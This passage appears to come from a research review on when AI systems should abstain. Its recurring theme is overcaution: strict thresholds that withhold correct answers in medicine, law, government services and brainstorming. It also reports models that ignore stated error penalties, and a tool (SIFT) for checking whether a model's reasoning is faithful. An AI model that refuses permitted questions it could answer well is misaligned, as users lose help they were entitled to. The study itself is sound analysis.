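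Evidence about whether users look elsewhere when a system declines is mostly anecdotal. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, one participant described switching to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, and others stopped using the system. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected accounts of what people did after poor answers of any kind. One user stopped because continuing was too much work, and another went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT was known to do well. That second reaction is easy to miss because records don't include the questions users have stopped asking.

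In a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, which Kireyev cites, about 45% of the users who left for good did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These figures cover only the users who left. The risk of losing a user depends on how many others had the same failures and stayed.

| Cost to the user | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction | 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 for an abstention, about 3.8 for a right answer (Nahar and colleagues) | Ratings by people who needed the answer |
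| Less help with a task | 69% accuracy after an abstention, 76% after a right suggestion (Papenmeier and colleagues) | The loss on questions that users can't answer alone |
| Rephrasing | 58% of non-empty follow-ups to a refusal (Kireyev) | The time it takes, and the rate after "I don't know" |
| Giving up | 3 to 17 points fewer follow-ups in seven of 13 comparisons (Kireyev) | Whether users come back |
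| Searching elsewhere | Nothing in these studies | The time spent |
| Turning to a worse source | Individual accounts only | How often it happens, and the errors that result |
| Less trust in later answers | No change in average accuracy ratings (Nahar and colleagues) | The effect of an abstention on the next answer |

The missing measurements that matter most for setting a threshold are how long users spend looking elsewhere and how often they turn to worse sources. If a user who gets "I don't know" finds a reliable page in two minutes, declining does little harm. If the user instead asks a less careful chatbot and accepts a wrong answer, the cautious system has not prevented the error and the user has also lost time.

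None of these experiments measured how people react when they learn that the system withheld a correct answer, so any value a developer chooses for ρ, the extra penalty on false rejections, is still a guess.

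## In which settings is a strict threshold too cautious?

A threshold is too cautious when users would be better off, on average, with the answers it makes the system withhold. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, whether the user can check it, what the user does when the system says "I don't know", and how well the system separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A test for any setting

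The error penalty λ depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it is lower when users check answers before acting on them. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Then λ is 9 and the answer threshold is 90%. If users catch two in three errors in time, and checking takes almost no time, λ falls to 3 and the threshold to 75%.

The user's next step can matter even more. Suppose someone who gets "I don't know" turns to another source, such as a friend or a web page, and accepts its answer. If that source is right with probability q, abstaining earns the user (1 + λ)q − λ on average. An answer from the system, which is right with probability p, earns (1 + λ)p − λ. The system should therefore answer whenever p is above q, whatever the penalty λ. For example, a system that is 70% likely to be right should answer if the user's other source is 60% likely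 to be right.

This calculation assumes that errors from both sources do equal harm and that looking elsewhere takes no time. If it does take time, the threshold should be even lower. A strict threshold makes sense when the alternative is a better source, or when the user would lose little by going without an answer.

Strictness also costs less when the system separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, as Yona and colleagues' simulation showed.

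### Medicine

Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (*Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, 2026) studied a chatbot built into the patient records of an academic medical centre, where staff can give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs-down before the chatbot replies. The best version used the wording of the question, the person's job and department, and which of two language models would reply. They tested it on 427 replies rated over a later 19-week period, of which staff had given 168 a thumbs-down.

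A system can use the same predictor to decide when to withhold a reply and when to attach a warning. A false alarm does more harm when withholding, because the user loses a useful reply instead of seeing an unnecessary warning. Unell and colleagues therefore suggest a high cut-off for withholding and a low one for warnings. The table shows five cut-offs, from highest to lowest.

| Replies flagged | Staff had rejected | Staff had accepted | Extra accepted replies flagged per extra rejected one |
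|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (for withholding) | 22 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 135 | 80 | 55 | 0.9 |
| 263 | 138 | 125 | 1.2 |
| 346 | 158 | 188 | 3.2 |
| 415 (for warnings) | 167 | 248 | 6.7 |

Staff had rejected all but three of the replies that the withholding setting flags, a precision of 0.88. But the setting catches only 13% of the rejected replies, so it would hardly change what staff see. They had rejected 39% of all the rated replies, and 36% of those that the system would still show. The warning setting catches 99% of the rejected replies, but it does so by flagging 97% of all replies, and staff would probably soon ignore a warning that appears so often.

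The last column gives the break-even penalty for each step, assuming the system withholds every flagged reply. At a λ of 1, the best of these cut-offs would withhold 135 replies, while the suggested setting withholds 25, so the suggested setting is far from too cautious. It suits users who lose less from a bad reply than they gain from a good one, which is plausible when a clinician can open the patient's record and see the mistake.

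A thumbs-down is not the same as an error, however. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 replies and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false statements and missing details. The nurse practitioners may have needed only a summary, or they may have missed some of the errors. If they missed errors, a predictor trained on their ratings will learn to let similar errors through to them. Staff rated only 1.6% of replies, and Unell and colleagues calculated these results from past ratings without withholding any replies.

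*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, EACL 2026) benchmarked language models on multiple-choice medical questions. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more advanced prompts made little difference. On medical exam questions, then, models tend to answer too readily, and developers have to add the caution themselves.

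The case for a lot of caution is strongest when the user is a patient, because a wrong dose can do lasting harm and few patients can check whether a dose is right. Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments also suggest that many people would confidently follow bad advice.

A strict threshold can be too cautious for patients who have no better source to ask. For example, two patients might ask a chatbot the same question, and its answer is 75% likely to be right. One can phone a nurse who would be right 95% of the time, so the chatbot should decline and suggest the call. The other would ask a relative who is right half the time, so declining would double that patient's chance of getting a wrong answer, from 25% to 50%.

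Some patients would do nothing if the system withheld an answer. If going without an answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, abstaining earns −1 instead of 0. With a wrong-answer penalty (λ) of 4, the confidence needed to answer then falls from 80% to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer who sets one high threshold for all medical questions assumes that every patient has a good alternative.

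### Legal research

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three commercial tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. Each tool searched a collection of legal documents and wrote an answer from what it found, and legal experts graded the answers by hand. The tools differed greatly in how often they gave incomplete answers, a category that includes refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or misleading |
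|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Ask Practical Law AI, which appears to be the most cautious tool, was no safer than Lexis+ AI. It gave 45 fewer accurate answers per hundred questions and about as many false ones, so no error penalty would make it the better choice. Nearly half of its direct answers were false or misleading, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4, which had no documents to search.

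The tool gave incomplete answers mostly because its library was small, not because it applied a strict standard for answering. It searched only practical guides by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools also searched cases and statutes. A lawyer who mistook the incomplete answers for caution would have trusted the tool's other answers too much.

Later tools did better while declining much less. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* put about 200 questions from law firms to three legal products and ChatGPT. The tools were between 78% and 81% accurate when they responded. Midpage failed to respond properly most often, eight times for lack of suitable sources and three times because of technical faults. ChatGPT had eight such failures, Counsel Stack four and Alexi two. These products were different from those in the 2024 test, and companies could withdraw before publication, so the results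 don't show how much the earlier tools have improved.

Vals AI also gave the questions to lawyers who worked without generative AI, and they were less accurate than every tool. When a tool declines to answer, the usual alternative is the lawyer's own research. If the lawyer would be right about 75% of the time, a 90% threshold would withhold many answers that were more likely to be right than the lawyer's own. The comparison is rough, since the lawyers' shorter answers lost marks for leaving things out. The lawyers also did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, where a higher threshold makes more sense.

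Lawyers can catch most errors by opening the cited case, but many evidently don't. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker doesn't count the filings that people checked, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Courts also can't rely on newer models to solve the problem. In one comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

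People who represent themselves in court have more trouble checking answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that their everyday wording and mistaken ideas about the law may lead to more false answers, and that a model will probably build on a mistaken premise instead of correcting it. The 2024 test provides some evidence against this conjecture. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, although there were only 22 of those and legal experts had chosen them.

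The right threshold for these users depends on what they want from the system. A strict threshold suits a request for a case to cite much better than a question about the deadline for responding to an eviction notice. Someone facing eviction needs to get the deadline from somewhere, so if the alternative is a web forum, a system that is more reliable than the forum should answer. Someone who wants a case to cite can often leave the citation out and lose little, but a court can penalise them for citing an invented one.

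### Government information

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about UK government services, such as benefits and visas, using only official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots with about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and the system now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, every 100 questions within its scope produce about 79 accurate answers, 9 inaccurate ones and 12 non-answers. The 9 are not all false, because an "inaccurate" answer often covers only part of the question.

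Whether the strict threshold is too cautious depends on how many of the 12 withheld answers would have been right. The break-even penalty is 2 if 8 would have been right and 0.5 if only 4 would have been.

GOV.UK Chat's developers thought some of its non-answers were unnecessary. In the first pilot, some people got no answer only because of how they had phrased the question, so the team had Chat ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The remaining caution is deliberate. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a partial answer or none is better than misleading information when guidance is limited or a question is out of scope. A language model also screens each answer before the user sees it, partly to block anything that amounts to advice.

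This policy suits most of the system's users because they have a good alternative. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, names GOV.UK's search and menus as the other ways to find the same guidance, and in tests Chat was about as quick and easy to use as the search. Someone who gets no answer therefore loses perhaps a minute or two. People lose more if they struggle with official pages or if their question depends on their own records. Some participants wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which Chat can't yet arrange.

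Every answer links to its source pages, so users can check it. But in earlier tests, the Government Digital Service (2024) found that some people thought the answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistake.

An example from the launch in May 2026 shows how hard that can be. *The Times* asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. According to Public Sector Network, Chat reportedly replied that the person would still be eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility depends on expected adjusted net income, not salary alone, so Chat needed more information to answer. A parent who trusted the reply could have planned a year's childcare around it. The service handled more than 15,000 questions in its first weeks, and the Government Digital Service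 (2026) reports that it performed as well as in the latest pilot.

People can also put such questions to a general chatbot, which will almost never decline to answer. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, gave 11 models questions that another model had written from GOV.UK pages. The models abstained on 0% to 1.4% of them. The program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so most of these rates are indistinguishable from zero.

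All the questions had answers on GOV.UK, so a model had reason to abstain only when it did not know the guidance, and the models did not always know it. Majithia and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well its claims matched the official guidance. OpenAI's o3 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. Only the poor answers are worth withholding, if a system can identify them. The answers were also long. ChatGPT 5.2 made about 14 more separate claims per answer than the official version, which gives users more to check.

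A model's confidence may not help much in finding its poor answers. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions repeatedly over ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, but also outdated facts presented as current and rules from one part of the UK presented as applying everywhere. A model that has learnt an old benefit rate from thousands of web pages may be very confident in it. Even a strict threshold would then let the old rate through, though it might withhold a correct answer about an obscure permit.

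These results suggest that GOV.UK Chat's 12% non-answer rate is a small drawback for most users. A much stricter threshold would be harder to justify if it led people to use general chatbots that answer almost everything.

### Scientific claims and checking tools

In science, a false claim that passes a check can mislead everyone who builds on it, while an unresolved claim can usually wait. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, designed a checking system around this difference. It works in four steps:

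1. A language model breaks a claim into conditions that must hold for the claim to be true, and marks at least one of them as critical.
2. A second model compares each condition with the published evidence and judges whether any sentence supports or contradicts it.
3. The system supports the claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition. It rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts even one, and otherwise reports that there is not enough information.
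4. If its confidence is below a cut-off, the system abstains.

Abdaljalil and colleagues assign the largest penalty to supporting a false claim, a smaller one to rejecting a true claim, and none to abstaining. In tests with six language models, abstaining on low-confidence claims greatly reduced errors while the models still judged a moderate share of the claims. Accuracy without abstention differed little between models.

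A penalty of zero for abstaining seems unrealistic for real users. A correct verdict also has zero penalty on this scale, so abstaining always scores at least as well as giving a verdict, and a system that declined every claim would get a perfect score. Abdaljalil and colleagues avoid that result by fixing how many claims the system must judge and then minimising errors among those. That number therefore determines how cautious the system is, and the ranking of errors doesn't help in choosing it.

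The confidence score also has a weakness, because it uses only the critical condition with the clearest evidence. A claim with one well-supported condition and two that barely pass will get high confidence, even though it is no more secure than its weakest condition. Raising the cut-off on such a score could withhold sound claims and still let weak ones through.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) present a system that judges whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The system declined to judge 51% of cases to keep its errors within a set limit. They call this rate unacceptable for most deployments and recommend using the tool to find uncertain cases for a person to review, rather than using it on its own.

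They also calculate how many cases such a tool should judge. Let κ be the coverage and π the share of cases in which the reasoning is unfaithful, which they assume to be 40%. The average cost per case is

κ × [π × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm] + (1 − κ) × cost of a review

A miss is unfaithful reasoning that the tool passes, and a false alarm is sound reasoning that it flags. The first part of the formula covers the cases the tool classifies, and the last part covers those it leaves to a person. The costs in the table are multiples of the cost of a false alarm.

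| Use | Cost of a miss | Cost of a review | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitoring | 20 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Content moderation | 10 | 2 | 62% |
| Scientific verification | 5 | 1 | 71% |
| Educational assessment | 3 | 1 | 78% |

The best coverage is lowest where a miss costs the most relative to a review. SIFT's 49% coverage is below all four of the best-coverage values, so by this calculation it is too cautious even for monitoring, where a miss costs as much as 40 reviews.

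The approach is more useful than the exact percentages, which depend on implausible error rates. Mohammad and colleagues used an error rate of 15.2% for SIFT when it judges half the cases, and 5.8% for a simpler detector that judges every case. If both figures were right, nobody would need to abstain, because the simpler detector would make fewer errors. In a separate comparison at 70% coverage, the two tools performed about equally well.

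SIFT was also more likely to decline translated reasoning, which made up 38% of the cases it declined but 12% of those it judged. If a public question-answering system had the same weakness, a strict threshold would withhold answers most often from people who write in less common languages, and some of them may have few other places to ask.

### Brainstorming and other low-stakes uses

Guessing is useful when a wrong answer does little harm. A person who half remembers a film will usually recognise its title at once, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a few seconds. If λ is therefore set at 0.05, the threshold is just under 5%, and the system should offer a title even if it estimates only a 10% chance that the title is right.

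The same reasoning applies to a programmer who asks what might be causing a fault. Suppose each suggestion takes a minute to test and the right one saves an hour. Then λ is about 1/60, and any cause that is more than 2% likely is worth mentioning. A system with a 75% threshold would suggest nothing unless it was at least 75% sure of one cause. When someone wants names for a café or ideas for a story, there may be no right answer, in which case a threshold based on the chance of being right doesn't apply.

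A strict threshold does the most needless damage when users can easily judge a system's suggestions and lose little if one is wrong. General assistants handle such requests alongside medical and legal ones, so a penalty that a developer chose with drug doses in mind can also suppress useful guesses about films. The wording of a question doesn't always reveal the stakes. "Which mushroom is this?" could come from someone doing a quiz or from someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom.

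## What can replace a single strict threshold?

A system would not need one strict threshold for every question if it adjusted its caution to what users say they will do with the answer. For example, it could be more cautious about identifying a mushroom when the user says they plan to eat it. The system can also give a doubtful answer and say that it is unsure, or pass the question to another model, a search engine or a person. Alternatively, the operator can use test data to choose a threshold that keeps errors below an agreed rate.

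### Stating the stakes

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether models become more cautious when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. The 11 models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered school maths problems, medical exam questions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as a reply and set the penalty λ at 1, 5, 25 or 100.

When the penalty λ is 100, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 99%, yet the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the maths problems. No model abstained on any of the medical questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At that penalty, a model that gets 6% wrong averages about −5 per question, which is worse than the 0 it would score by declining every question. In one maths reply, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that "I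 don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

The stated penalty had more effect on the science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. That increase is still far too small, since no model got more than about 74% of these questions right.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, at penalties from 0.1 to 100. They also asked the models for their confidence and applied the threshold λ/(1+λ) to it in code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because its average confidence was only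 51% and a threshold above 90% made it decline nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% and stayed further below zero.

Models may respond poorly partly because they don't do the calculation unprompted. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) varied the ratio of reward to penalty from 8:−1 to 1:−8 on multiple-choice questions with four options. At 8:−1, even a blind guess gains points on average, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 3–6% of the GPQA questions. At 1:−8, where the confidence threshold is 89%, they declined only 5–22%.

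The same three models did much better at a pure gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize. They refused to open a box 97–100% of the time at 1:−8 and at most 5% of the time at 8:−1. They worked out the expected score in 95 of 100 sampled replies to the gamble, compared with 4 of 100 replies to the exam questions.

The remedy was to split the task into three separate calls: answer the question, estimate the confidence, then decide whether to give the answer. At 1:−8, this raised the average score of six models from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA. Putting the same three steps into one prompt barely helped. The method needs three calls per question instead of one, and on GPQA the models would still have scored higher by declining every question.

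### Mentioning abstention matters more than the penalty

Simply inviting a model to abstain can greatly change its behaviour, which makes these experiments hard to interpret. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the invitation from that of the stated threshold in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

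The jump from 20% to 91% does not by itself show that the models were following the threshold. Moon suggests checking whether a model ever declines a question at a low threshold and then answers it at a higher one, which it should never do if it applies the threshold to a fixed estimate of its accuracy. Without the extra line, one version showed this inconsistency on 40% of the questions. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was right, though they had to choose without writing out any reasoning first.

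Code that compares a confidence score with the threshold can't be inconsistent in this way. Moon tested this approach with a score based on the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. The approach clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%.

Announcing a reward for abstaining seems to work better than announcing a penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, lists principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's right answers fell from about 45 to 36 per hundred questions and its wrong ones from about 52 to 20, which gives a break-even penalty of about 0.28.

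That is a good trade for most users, but the model was not maximising the announced score. The payoffs set a threshold of 70%, and only 64.5% of its answers were right. It scored about 34 points per hundred questions, but would have scored 40 by abstaining every time.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, without the list of principles. When they multiplied the penalty for a wrong answer by 100, about 42% of the answers given were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to +40 cut that share to about 29%, with a wide margin of error. An ideal test-taker would never answer under that rule, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it had.

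Newer models may respond better to a stated threshold. According to Moon, the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which included Gemini 3 Pro, abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports the most recent test, which used 12 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models had to calculate properties of steel beams and spinning disks, including some that could not exist because the load or speed was past the breaking point.

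Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design without any warning, so a penalty could not improve their results on these. Some other models changed sharply when the prompt gave +1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to all 18, without rejecting any sound ones. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 sound beams under the same rule. Yang and Wang tested only one penalty, and their prompt also drew attention to the option of declining, so the results don't establish that these models would adjust to a penalty of 2 or 50. Recognising an impossible beam is also a different skill from recognising a half-remembered date.

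### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Models that don't already respond to stated penalties might learn to through training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied between 0 and 10 and was stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose steadily with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points. The rate differed by 34 points across separate models, each trained at a single penalty. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying ones, did slightly better overall than the model trained with varying penalties.

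Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report a similar result for Qwen3-14B. They trained it on requested thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. Its coverage was only 2.0 percentage points lower at 85% than at 65%. A comparison model was given the same thresholds in its prompts but had a fixed penalty in its reward. Its coverage fell by 2.2 points, so varying the reward did not make the model respond more to the requested threshold.

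The reward formula may explain this. For a requested threshold t, the reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If all eight sampled replies to a question are answers, raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers every reward by 0.3. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group. The threshold affects training directly only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

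A separate selector worked better. Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to predict whether a given answer was right, and ordinary code compared its prediction with the requested threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector let through about 26 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones per hundred questions, averaged over the two test thresholds. A filter using the original model's judgment of its own answers let through about 16 right and 4.6 wrong. Training all three versions of the selector took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs.

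Someone still has to supply the stakes of each question. Users rarely do, but the operator can estimate them. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. From these comparisons they calculated an error penalty L for each of 15,000 questions, and they checked a selection against human judgments. In the main setting, declining an answerable question also loses 2 points, so the threshold for each question is (L − 2)/(1 + L). That is 40% for L = 4 and 86% for L = 20, compared with 80% and 95% if declining lost no points.

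Newer models did not always score better on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score was slightly lower. Letting models reason before answering also produced more right answers and fewer justified refusals. Half the questions in this benchmark call for a refusal, which favours cautious models more than ordinary use would.

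### Answering with honest doubt

A system can also give a doubtful answer and say that it is doubtful. Suppose we ask a model ten times for the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, and it answers 1911 six times and 1903 four times. It could reply that the year was probably 1911 but might have been 1903. Yona and colleagues call this *faithful uncertainty*, meaning the doubt a model expresses in words matches how much its answers would vary if asked repeatedly.

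A model that adds "this may be wrong" to every reply does not meet the definition. If it hedges as heavily on the capital of France as on the Nobel date, users cannot tell from the hedge which answer to check.

Faithful uncertainty lets the system keep its right answers. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right, it withholds all 100 under a strict threshold. A model with faithful uncertainty gives all 100 with a hedge, and each user can decide whether 60% is good enough for their purpose.

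Yona and colleagues argue that this is easier than withholding only the errors, because the model needs to detect only its own uncertainty, not whether the answer is true. But because the hedge reflects only that uncertainty, a model that gives the same outdated benefit rate on every try will state it without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them. Users also can't infer from a faithful hedge how often the answer is right, unless the model's consistency happens to match its accuracy.

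Current models are some way from this goal. In earlier work that Yona and colleagues cite, leading models usually sounded sure even when their answers varied from one attempt to the next. Training them to hedge is difficult because an example that teaches a model to doubt a fact becomes misleading once the model has learnt that fact. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, whether or not it is uncertain of the answer.

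The larger objection is that users may ignore or dislike hedges. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be small, such as a flag on one date or one line of code, but they did not test how people react. Yang and Wang cite research in which users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations, so hedges could help users judge accuracy better.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Do and Geyer's study using biographies, which suggests that how a system hedges matters. Participants made better judgments when the system made its wrong facts vague than when it highlighted them. Vague wording makes the doubt part of the answer, so readers can't overlook it.

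Showing a hedged answer can do more harm than good if too many users ignore the hedge. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right. Half of the users have a λ of 0.5 and gain 0.4 points on average by using it. The other half have a λ of 4 and lose 1 point on average by using it, so they should disregard it. Showing the hedged answer is better than withholding it if fewer than 40% of the second group use it anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, in which nearly everyone followed bad advice, suggest that an unhedged answer would fail this test. Those experiments did not include the measurements needed to tell whether a hedged answer would pass.

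### Passing the question on

When one model abstains, the question can go to a less cautious one. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in a *cascade*, which gives each question first to the most cautious model, trained with a λ of 10. If that model abstains, the question goes to the model trained at 5, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0. The user gets the first answer any of them gives.

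On the logic puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right and made more errors than the cascade. The model trained at a λ of 1 solved only 77.5% of the puzzles, but it got about 3% wrong, compared with 11.5% for the cascade. The cascade is better than that model only for users whose own λ is below about 1.2.

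The results on MATH show where most of the extra errors come from.

| System | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained at λ = 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 1 | 77.0 |
| Model trained at λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 1 | 81.4 |
| Cascade without the λ = 0 model | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | **81.7** |
| Full cascade | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 | 80.0 |

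The last model in the cascade answers almost every problem that the earlier models left unanswered. It adds 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones per hundred problems, which helps only users with a λ below about 0.46. Stopping one model earlier is better for everyone else. At a λ of 1, however, this shorter cascade beats the single model by 0.3 points, and the operator has to train and run four models instead of one.

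The full cascade makes more sense as a way to save computation. Asking the no-penalty model 16 times and taking the most common answer got 91.1% right, only about one point more than the cascade, and used ten times as many queries.

A system can also ask the same model again, since its replies vary. Mohamadi and colleagues let the λ = 1 model try each logic puzzle up to 64 times and took the first reply that wasn't an abstention. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Errors rose from about 3% to 7%, so asking repeatedly is worthwhile for users with a λ below about 3.75. This beat the cascade on both counts with a single model, though the hardest puzzles needed many attempts. On MATH, the same method with up to 16 attempts got 90.3% of problems right, with an average of 1.43 queries per problem.

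A system that is unsure of an answer can often look it up. A system that searches for everything doesn't need to know when it is unsure, but it is slow and expensive. Yona and colleagues argue that confidence should decide when to search and how far to trust the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, searching only when confidence is below 75% cuts the number of searches from 1,000 to 400. The other 600 answers, which the system never checks, still include 60 errors. The search can also return a wrong or outdated page, and a model that can't judge its own knowledge may replace a right answer with the page's wrong one.

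A person is usually the most expensive recipient. Suppose the person would be right with probability q, and each referral costs k, measured in right answers. Referring the question then earns (1 + λ)q − λ − k on average, compared with (1 + λ)p − λ for the system's own answer. The system should refer the question when

p < q − k/(1 + λ)

If a nurse is right 95% of the time and a call costs half as much as a right answer is worth, the system should refer questions below 70% confidence at a λ of 1, and below 85% at a λ of 4. If the call costs twice as much as a right answer is worth, the system should never refer a question at a λ of 1.

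An operator with a fixed number of staff may not know k. Lei and colleagues show that a shared limit on follow-up requests is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each needless refusal. The operator can therefore raise the penalty until the staff can handle the remaining questions.

### Choosing the cut-off from data

*Conformal abstention* chooses a cut-off that limits how often users get a wrong answer, without requiring the confidence scores to be calibrated. Suppose an operator wants no more than 5% of questions to end in a wrong answer:

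1. The operator collects 99 typical questions with known answers and has the system answer all of them, with a confidence score for each.
2. The operator ranks the wrong answers by confidence. Suppose the five highest scores are 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82.
3. The operator sets the cut-off at the fifth score, so the system shows only answers with confidence above 0.82.

The system now gives wrong answers to four of the 99 questions. It will give a wrong answer to the next question only if its confidence in that answer is above 0.82, which would put the answer among the five most confident errors in the set of 100. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, each of the 100 is equally likely to be in that position, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5 in 100. This limit holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though the system will then decline more often.

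As Terven and colleagues point out, the guarantee limits the chance that a question ends in a wrong answer, not the share of wrong answers among those that users see. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, 12% of the given answers were wrong even with a 5% limit on that chance. The guarantee also does not restrict how many right answers the system withholds. It holds on average over all questions and all possible test samples, so the error rate can be much higher on one topic, or after an unlucky choice of 99 questions.

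Zong and colleagues describe a rule that limits the share of shown answers that are wrong. To guarantee with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 shown answers in the test sample, even if all of them are right, and more if the operator compares several cut-offs.

Wagner used a similar method on fresh data to check the two limits described earlier. The lowest error rate that a threshold on answerability alone could guarantee was between 31% and 61%, depending on the model, because questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong give similar results on a test of answerability.

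All these guarantees fail when the questions change. Terven and colleagues used ordinary calibration with no formal guarantee, but their results show how large the effect can be. They tuned their selector on TriviaQA and requested a threshold of 65%, so at most about 35% of the answers given should have been wrong. With the same settings, 16% were wrong on new TriviaQA questions but 46% were wrong on NaturalQuestions, where the system would have scored better by declining every question. Moon's cut-off also transferred poorly, doing worse than the plain "I abstain" instruction when he chose it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%.

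A guarantee can also fail if the questions stay the same but their answers change, as when a government raises a benefit rate. If users ask again after an "I don't know", the system has extra chances to give a wrong answer, which the calculation did not allow for.

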